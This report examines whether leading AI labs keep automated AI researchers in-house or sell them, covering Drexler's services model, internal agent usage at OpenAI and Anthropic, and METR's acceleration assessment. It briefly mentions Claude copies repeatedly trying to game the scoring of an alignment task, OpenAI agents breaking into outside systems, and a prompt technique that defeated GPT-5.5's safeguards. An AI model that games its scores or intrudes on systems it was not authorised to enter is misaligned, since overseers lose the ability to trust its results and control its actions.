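# Automated AI researchers: kept inside the leading labs or sold as services

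## Two ways automated AI research could spread

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does AI research and engineering, such as designing, running and analysing experiments, with little human help. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies (or "labs"), claims to have a complete one. OpenAI aims to build one by March 2028. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company's current system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

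Suppose a lab builds an automated AI researcher and owns enough chips to run 30,000 copies at once. It can put them all to work on its own next model, or rent them to thousands of outside firms, including banks, drug makers and other AI developers. The number is realistic, since about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026 (Aditya Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). However, none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

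A lab can use its chips to run automated researchers that speed up its own work, or rent those researchers out for revenue that can buy more chips. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that income from selling access may come to look small beside what a lab could gain by using its best systems itself. Their argument is about future systems, and they concede that there is little public evidence on what labs do in-house. Rivals face a faster competitor if the lab keeps its automated researchers to itself, but can use the same researchers to work on their own models if it rents them out.

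The public gets new products and services from the rented copies, but also any harm that some customers do with them. It may see nothing for a long time from the copies that stay inside the labs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often fix problems in released systems after outsiders notice them, and that purely internal use lacks this check.

How much the choice matters depends on whether research leads compound, meaning that a lead grows because the better system speeds up work on its own successor. If they do, and one lab keeps its automated researchers to itself, that lab could pull away from everyone else. It might even gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. Wide access, or several labs moving at a similar speed, would make a multipolar outcome more likely,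 in which several actors hold comparable power. Experts disagree about whether automation will accelerate AI progress at all. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, some participants expected an explosion of capability and others an early plateau (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Builds AI*).

### Where an automated researcher enters the work

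To build a better model, researchers choose an idea, write the code to try it, run small experiments, train a full-size model with the changes that worked, and test the result, which suggests the next ideas. Toner and colleagues divide this work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, and research engineers, who write code, fix bugs, collect data and monitor experiments to prevent crashes. They also rank the tasks from easiest to hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership.

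Automation has begun with lower-level research tasks, but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks that involved launching one, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users.

AI agents can already carry out the whole research cycle when a problem has a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and gave each one a known fault, such as deception, to repair in another model. The agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), checked the result against safety benchmarks and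 tried again. Across ten such faults, the agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these faults partly because public benchmarks could be used to measure whether a repair had worked, without relying on human judgement.

Models have been less successful at inventing new techniques. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This is an early result based on a comparison with one technique, but accounts from inside OpenAI are consistent with it. The company's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind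 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But some colleagues who work on the earlier, larger phase of training said they had developed some solutions with an agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas.

These differences make "automated" a matter of degree. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it finds the problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved. The 30,000 imagined researchers would be at or near AL5.

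The stages that still need people also limit the value of automating the others. This is Amdahl's law, which Toner and colleagues use as one of their models of the future. If coding and experiments take half of a project's time and agents cut that half to nothing, the project finishes twice as fast, and adding more coding agents can't speed it up further.

### Copies and chips

A human expert takes decades to educate and can hold only one job at a time. An AI developer pays to train a model once, producing a file of numbers called the model weights, and whoever holds the weights can run as many copies of the model as their chips allow. Stix and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $40 million to train and a few cents per query. They suggest that, by the same logic, a company could go from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions.

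A small experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of what copies can do. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own workspace, with a forum they all shared. They studied how a weak model can teach a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the student ended up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 in seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000, or $2,000 a copy. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant gain. The copies had also repeatedly tried to game the scoring.

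So parallel copies help most when a problem benefits from many attempts and a reliable test can identify the best one. Autoscience, a start-up that sells automated machine-learning research, uses this approach. Its founder told R&D World, in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, that the company has 100 systems work independently on the same goal and keeps the best results, though the claim that this works well is the company's own. Thirty thousand copies of one model are probably less useful than 30,000 different people, because the copies have the same training and are likely to share its blind spots.

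The supply of chips limits the copies because each one needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. If 30,000 copies each used one GPU for experiments, as the agents of Chen and colleagues did, they would occupy 30,000 GPUs in addition to the hardware that runs them. Experiments on full-size models need far more GPUs. Research budgets are therefore likely to shift from salaries to hardware as automation proceeds. Partly for this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking capital's share of research spending in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

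Because of the same limit, keeping automated researchers in-house competes with renting them out. A lab that sells access to a model still has the model, but it can't use the chip time it sells for its own research. This trade-off is sharper when chips are scarce. In a May 2026 newsletter that appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it.

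### Use, methods and results

Access to a lab's AI involves three separate questions: who may use the model, who learns the methods behind it, and who receives the results of its research. The answers often differ, but talking about a lab "sharing" or "hoarding" its AI treats the three questions as one.

**Who may use the model.** Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model it built, even if outsiders can use the model too. (Stix and colleagues use the term only for systems that are available to the developer alone.) A research service is AI research capability that outsiders can buy, usually while the model stays on the seller's computers. The engineer Eric Drexler has described advanced AI as an economy of such task-focused services. The seller of a service can raise the price, refuse a customer or switch the service off. A developer permanently gives up these powers over a model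 by publishing it as open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights.

A customer who rents an automated researcher sees its output but learns little about the data and training procedures used to create it. Anthropic, for example, sells its models widely but closely guards its methods. In late 2026 it let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data on the pace of its research, then redacted much of the resulting report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details of what was speeding up its research were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

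Some knowledge gets out anyway, or its owners publish it. A spillover is the part of one developer's research that helps others who did not pay for it. A famous example is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design that underlies nearly all of today's major language models. According to R&D World, OpenAI was among the companies that moved quickly on it and gained years of advantage. Automated researchers may speed up spillovers because they can read and test published work quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on a benchmark where an AI must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

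Automated AI research could spread through its results, such as a better model, a cheaper training method or a safety fix. Autoscience's product Mira puts improvements directly into a customer's models, so the customer gets the results without having the system that found them. A lab that keeps its automated researchers entirely in-house may still sell the next model they help to build. The public then benefits from the research, but later, at the lab's price, and without being able to direct it.

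### Patterns between keeping and selling

Between one lab that keeps everything and a market open to all lie several arrangements, and each answers the three questions differently.

| Pattern | Who may use the strongest model | Who learns the methods | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab keeps its lead to itself | That lab's staff | That lab, apart from leaks | That lab, then buyers of its later products |
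| Several labs each keep their best system | Each lab's own staff | Each lab learns its own, plus what leaks from the others | Each lab, then buyers of competing products |
| Vetted customers only | The lab and the customers it approves | Mainly the lab | The lab and approved customers |
| Delayed release | The lab at first, paying customers later | Mainly the lab | The lab at first, customers later |
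| Open sale as a research service | Any paying customer, rivals included | Mainly the lab | The lab and its customers |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough chips | Anyone can study the model; the training recipe stays private unless the developer publishes it | Anyone who runs the model |

When several labs each keep their best system to themselves, they share power that no one else can access. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), similarly describes late 2026 as a time when AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than anything the public can use. Such a world could be multipolar and still leave most governments and firms dependent on a few suppliers.

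Trusted access means selling or lending a model only to vetted customers. A lab can apply it to a whole model or to particular uses of one. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public but allowed sensitive cybersecurity requests only from users it had vetted, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes. Anthropic was more restrictive with its Mythos model that month, publishing benchmark scores but withholding the model from general release, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Restricting particular uses depends on safeguards that users cannot easily bypass. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a prompt technique that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final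 version.

Under delayed release, everyone gets the model eventually, so the release lag matters most. This is the time between a model's first wide use inside its lab and its availability to outsiders. Stix and colleagues report that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Lags vary, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what the labs tell them. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Toner and colleagues expect a company to hold its best model back for longer as research automation becomes more important to its competitive position, and they want companies to disclose the gap.

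The same delay in releasing a model also holds back more progress as research speeds up. METR estimated in November 2026, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the pace, a six-month delay holds back as much progress as a twelve-month delay would have before.

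## Drexler's picture of AI research as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could come to speed up its own development without a self-improving machine. He proposed a model he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which many systems each perform particular tasks, including developing new services. Earlier studies of very advanced AI had long pictured a single machine that improves itself. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers, including Bostrom, examined how anyone could control such a machine.

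### From research tasks to services

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop held the same month, Drexler (2019) reduced the argument to a few questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, which is "a bunch of tasks to automate", and automating those tasks produces technology that helps improve itself.

In the report, Drexler gives the argument as a syllogism. Suppose advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate all human tasks. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so advances in AI will make it possible to automate them too. The conclusion follows, but the first premise is a hypothesis, and the argument doesn't establish how fast automation will go or which tasks will go first.

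Drexler also argues that designing a training algorithm, building a benchmark, searching for a better network design and designing a chip are different jobs, and that none of them requires competence at everything. The jobs are loosely coupled, so a developer can automate one without automating the rest. By 2019, researchers already had programs that tuned a network's settings or searched for new designs. People still had to define the range of options to search, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

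Suppose one service finds a better training algorithm, a second uses it to train a better coding system, and that system helps write the next version of the first service. Each part has improved with help from the others, but no part has rewritten itself. Drexler compares this to the human research community, where loosely connected groups improve the whole field without anyone in charge of "self"-improvement.

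In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler described AI agents as useful products of the technology but not central to producing it. His case against the self-improving agent is that anyone able to build one would already have tools that can do AI development. They could use those tools directly in ordinary research, where people can inspect and test each part. Combining them into one sealed agent would be harder and add little value.

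This shows that rapid progress doesn't require a self-improving agent. Drexler still thought that someone would probably build one unless others actively prevented it.

Some accounts present the model with more certainty than Drexler does. According to an abstract of a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, superintelligence will arise from a vast collection of services for bounded tasks, such as translation or medical diagnosis, rather than from one general agent. Drexler writes that broad services "will (or readily could)" come before such agents, and in his slides he describes the model as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. The prescriptive part is advice about how to build AI safely, which developers could ignore. The blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several months of conversations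 with Drexler, called his ideas important but expressed scepticism about many of the conclusions.

### Who would hold the services

Drexler uses "service" to mean any task performed for a client, whether or not it is sold, and the client may be another computer program. In a self-driving car, for example, he counts perception and planning as services to the car's other components. He mentions that cloud companies were promoting "AI as a service" to other firms, but only as one example of how people were already using AI.

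Drexler discusses ownership in a short section near the end of the report. When he wrote, many independent groups, mostly in companies and universities, were doing leading AI research, and he thought this could continue even with strong automation. But he also expected automation to increase the advantages of private tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. If those private tools sharply accelerated progress, wide gaps could open between competitors and leave one leader with most of the strongest capabilities. He doesn't predict which outcome will happen. He notes that governments might see benefits in either. Concentration would make central control easier, while dividing complementary capabilities among organisations could make them more interdependent and more transparent to one another.

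Drexler also accepts that applying AI to AI research could open a large gap between first and second place, and that a large enough gap in areas such as economic production or hacking could let the leader shape what happens to the world. But he warns against assuming that powerful technology always has this effect. Bostrom's "superpowers" are relative, so at most one actor can have a particular superpower at a time. If two rivals both have AI that would look astonishing today, neither has a superpower over the other. Whether one side gets far enough ahead depends on the path development takes, and Drexler calls the outcome "potentially subject to choice".

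Drexler expects AI research capacity to spread widely, "beyond any 'box'". The box comes from a thought experiment in which people try to confine one powerful AI. Drexler argues that the rest of the world's AI systems will together be more capable than any single system. This is a reason to doubt that one system will hold most of the world's AI capability. One company could still hold most of it, because a thousand systems in one company's data centre would also be outside the box in this sense, so the passage doesn't imply that many organisations will share the technology.

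Drexler's remarks on competition also need careful reading. He says one advantage of CAIS is that developers can have several systems propose designs, others criticise them and others try to break them. These systems must be independent of each other, but one lab could own them all. He treats competition between developers as a possibility, saying that if several compete and their success is measured by demand, they will have an incentive to build systems whose advice is appealing rather than good. In the afterword he does expect AI services to be part of "a competitive world context", but he doesn't say what the competitors will sell.

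Drexler therefore leaves open whether anyone would sell automated AI research. He expects many systems and some kind of competition, but his argument about tasks does not depend on whether there is a market.

### Separable tasks and separate owners

Drexler illustrates the benefits of specialisation with Adam Smith's account of pin-making, in which each worker performs one or a few steps. Smith's pin-makers all worked in one small factory. Dividing the work made them more productive, but it didn't turn each step into a separate business.

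The same is true of AI research. Suppose a lab turns the research cycle into five services, for proposing experiments, coding, training, testing and choosing the next step. These services are separable if each one can use the previous one's output without knowing how it was produced. The lab could then replace its own testing service with one from an outside firm, as long as the new service accepted the same inputs and returned the same kind of result. So separability makes it technically possible for the lab to use outside services, but doesn't give it a reason to.

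A lab could run each of the five services in-house or buy it, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. The tasks and the connections between them are the same in all 32, so we can't predict which arrangement a lab will choose just from knowing that research is modular. For a market to develop, someone must be willing to sell a service for less than it would cost the lab to do the work itself, and the lab must be willing to show an outsider some of what it is working on.

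Drexler himself describes the centralisation of organisations, the integration of their tools and the structure of research tasks as "distinct considerations, and only loosely coupled". Anthropic's internal platform shows that one company can already run a great deal of research internally, with the work divided into separate tasks.

Modularity also allows a lab to sell some services and keep others. Drexler separates basic AI research, which produces algorithms, training methods and research tools, from the development of applications for the outside world. The products of basic research feed back into further research, whereas most applications do not. He draws this distinction for safety reasons, arguing that basic research could go very fast while people set its direction and monitored it from outside. But a lab could also use it to decide what to sell, offering translation, engineering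 design and customer support to everyone while keeping the systems that improve its training methods. The public would then see a thriving market in AI services that left out the ones most important to a research lead.

Other parts of the report suggest that a large developer would have advantages even in a market. Drexler describes self-driving cars that send their experience to one central development team. A fleet of *N* cars gathers experience *N* times as fast as one car, and the cost of learning from it per car is only 1/*N* as much. He expected this kind of centralised learning to dominate the development of advanced AI agents. It gives a developer a reason to have many people use its systems, but also makes catching up harder for a small developer.

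### One general model under many services

More than four years after the report appeared, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks at much lower cost. The report had given Barnett the impression that developers would instead train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, though he conceded that Drexler may not have intended this.

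Drexler thought it would be surprising if any single network design were best at choosing moves in the board game Go, identifying faces and translating English into French. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge.

Barnett illustrated the difference with invented numbers. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a separate system for each task. Alternatively, a developer could spend $999 billion on one general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but the general model quickly becomes far cheaper:

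| Tasks automated | Total cost with separate training | Total cost with one general model | Average cost per task with the general model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | about $101 billion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion | about $2 billion |

If costs follow this pattern, automation could come suddenly once someone has paid for the general model. Barnett contrasted this with the more gradual progress expected by the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

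The high initial cost also limits the number of suppliers. Barnett suggested that a company a hundred times behind the leader would have almost no market share, but he gave no data for this, and the claim seems too strong for simple tasks. A customer who only needs adequate translation might prefer a weaker model that costs less to run. Barnett also expected developers to compress general models into cheaper, specialised ones, but he thought most of these would come from a few base models. Faults in a base model could therefore spread through the economy, although a small number of developers might also be easier to control.

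A market with few suppliers can still have many customers. In Barnett's example, the owner has spent $999 billion before the model does any useful work, and each new use adds only $1 billion in costs. The owner can recover its investment faster by selling the model for as many uses as possible. This is a reason to sell access, but not necessarily for every use. The same general model might answer customers' questions and carry out AI research, and the owner could sell the first use widely while restricting the second.

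Drexler anticipated some of this reasoning in 2019, when he noted that developers could spread even large training costs over an indefinite number of systems. But his main example was a fleet of cars that all do similar work. Foundation models spread the cost over tasks as different as translation, programming and medical advice, which strengthens the economic case for a few large developers.

When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he acknowledged that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology could now provide many of them. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex to be worth building. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected.

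But he maintained that the abstract model still fitted well. Developers use further training and instructions to focus a general model on a particular task, so such a model can make specialised services easier to create. He added that developers were already using language models to generate training data for other language models, which is one service helping to build another. OpenAI's agents have succeeded more at some research tasks than others, which is consistent with this defence, since automation is still advancing task by task even though general-purpose models do the work.

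This defence concerns how AI systems divide up work. In his review, Drexler skipped a block of twelve sections, including those on decisive advantage, the spread of research capacity and centralisation, because he considered them outside the review's focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise. So the review doesn't show whether foundation models changed his mind about who would hold the services.

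## How the leading labs use AI researchers internally

Most of what outsiders know about automated research inside the leading labs comes from the labs' own published figures. Anthropic estimates the share of its research that AI does and how independently the AI works. OpenAI measures how long its agents run, how much they cost and how often they succeed. These figures don't directly show whether automation is making the companies' models improve faster. METR tried to answer that question for Anthropic and released its assessment on 5 November 2026.

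### The share of Anthropic's research that Claude does

Anthropic rates its research and engineering work on Epoch AI's AL0–AL5 scale, and more than 90% of it is at AL3 or above. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work with people supervising (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. That leaves roughly two-thirds of the work at AL3, where Claude did large portions while people made decisions along the way and combined the pieces.

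Anthropic used its own models to assign these ratings, as it noted when it published them in September. If the models overrate their own contribution, the 26% is too high. That bias wouldn't explain the steep rise since February unless it had also grown.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that a company-wide average can hide projects that AI already runs almost alone. Suppose a lab has four projects of equal size. The average is 25% whether AI leads every task in one project and none in the others, or a quarter of the tasks in each. Only the first case includes a line of research in which people no longer make the detailed decisions. The researchers therefore want companies to report the level for each type of task and to identify any project in which AI leads everything.

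The count of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time may include idle sessions. Anthropic has reported elsewhere that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the count does include idle sessions and the 80% figure applies to all 30,000 agents, only about 6,000 would be working at a given moment.

AI also does most of the checking. Anthropic's monitoring models flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what agents did) each week for possible harmful behaviour, or one to two in every thousand. That implies the platform produces 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. Human safety reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week, though researchers presumably also look at some of their own agents' work. Anthropic couldn't do research on this scale if people had to read every transcript.

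Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that people at the leading companies still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to take major steps, such as releases. In one Anthropic project, however, AI agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

### Agent time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its agents' running time in agent-workdays of eight continuous hours. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to its September report. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. The ratio had risen to 5.7 by OpenAI's November update, *The jagged frontier*.

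This ratio can give an exaggerated impression, because an agent that runs around the clock completes three agent-workdays each day. A ratio of 5.7 is therefore equivalent to slightly less than two agents per researcher running continuously. Researchers tend to run more agents for shorter periods. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least sixteen.

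Spending has risen even faster. OpenAI values the tokens its agents use (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) at the prices it charges outside customers. The table combines the August figures with later ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives the later figures. A researcher at the 90th percentile outspends 90% of colleagues.

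| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

At the October rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth of tokens in a 250-day working year. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, but an outside firm working the same way would have to pay about this much per researcher. So even if a lab sells its best model, few customers may be able to use it as intensively as the lab does. Wildeford makes this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, and loosely estimates that AI companies apply 10,000 times more computing power to their AI systems than ordinary users can.

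OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

Between March and October, the share of tasks the agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. In its September report, OpenAI said it judges success with an AI classifier, and only on tasks whose outcome it can establish. Staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so the March and October tasks may not be equally difficult.

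Agents remain weakest at the parts of research that require judgement. High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in the first eight months of the year. TechRadar reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that their seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. But agents have become good at fixing problems with OpenAI's internal research software. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with such problems, and one team has stopped holding them.

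It is less clear how much all this has accelerated OpenAI's progress. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. On OpenAI's internal version, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI estimates that the field has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods and benchmarks differ, but the 17% difference is small beside the elevenfold rise in agent running time, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity.

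### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trains models, figures on computing power and spending on agents, and internal surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

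The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Both indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In its simplest form, the probability *P* that a model of ability *θ* succeeds at a task of difficulty *b* is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

If a model's ability equals the difficulty, it has a 50% chance of success. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne describes a version of Anthropic's index that covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results linked the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's index can't be compared directly with scores on Epoch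 AI's.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores against time, fits one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later, and divides the second slope by the first. METR reported that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR estimates, based partly on the interviews and internal data, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower. The comparison could also exaggerate the change if progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

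METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, for example, it would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

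METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one. However, its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in this finding.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could reveal how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a conclusion depended on redacted material. The case that AI caused the acceleration therefore depends largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Pistillo and colleagues add that the assessment was supposed to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety,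 but this check was dropped partway through.

METR had some independence from the company it was assessing. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free tokens. Its team members disagreed about some of the findings. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR found acceleration because it expected to.

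Anthropic's own estimates were lower, but rose as it included newer models. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR says its figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Both of Anthropic's figures fall within METR's confidence interval.

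Whether progress has doubled matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities and includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, said Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold already. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has said only that it may cross it soon. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including its position on the policy, in the coming weeks.

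### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees give far higher figures than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

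Amdahl's law means both figures could be right. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work that determines progress 12 times as fast, while the rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish, takes as long as before. The whole process then goes about twice as fast. But there is good reason to think staff also overestimate their own gains.

In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI tools had made them a median of three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests that its staff may have been thinking of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

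Critics had raised the same problem with Anthropic's earlier surveys. A May review by METR (2026) of the company's February risk report found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. When Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called on the company to explain what it had asked and how long people had spent answering, or to consider leaving such figures out.

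The amount of code that staff produce is a more objective measure. Anthropic said its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate how this affected researchers' total output, given that coding is only part of their job. In every model, coding agents alone had more than doubled it. But he had to assume that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and the true gain is smaller if AI writes longer code to do the same job. Other people at METR disagree with his conclusion.

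### How far internal models are ahead

Anthropic's strongest models in METR's assessment were not available to the public. The company gave METR codenames for three of them. The Indian Express reports that one finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. The oldest had been finished for between three and four months when METR published its report on 5 November.

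This is not yet a release lag, because Anthropic had not released the oldest model when METR reported, and staff might have started using it widely some time after its training finished. As a partial comparison, OpenAI was running experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July 2026 and had introduced GPT-6 Astra by early September, less than two months later. But those experiments may have started earlier, and OpenAI spent some of that time adding security measures after its agents broke into outside systems.

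A model can also have two release lags, a short one for vetted customers who get it first and a longer one for everyone else. This is particularly relevant to restricted models such as Mythos.

Another approach is to compare the scores of a lab's best internal and public models, then convert the gap into time:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

A 5-point gap would equal 4.3 months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate of 16.4, and 2.1 months if Epoch AI's rate doubled to 28. A gap on Anthropic's index is harder to convert to months because its points are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A lab may also do especially well on its internal benchmarks because it has worked hardest on the skills they measure.

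Keeping models unreleased can also make progress look slower than it is. Mowshowitz accepts that, judging only by Anthropic's public models, one could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace otherwise hasn't changed. He argues that this explanation fails once the newer internal models are included. Outsiders who rely on public releases may therefore learn that progress has accelerated only after a lab has benefited from it for several months.

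### Results from models outsiders cannot use

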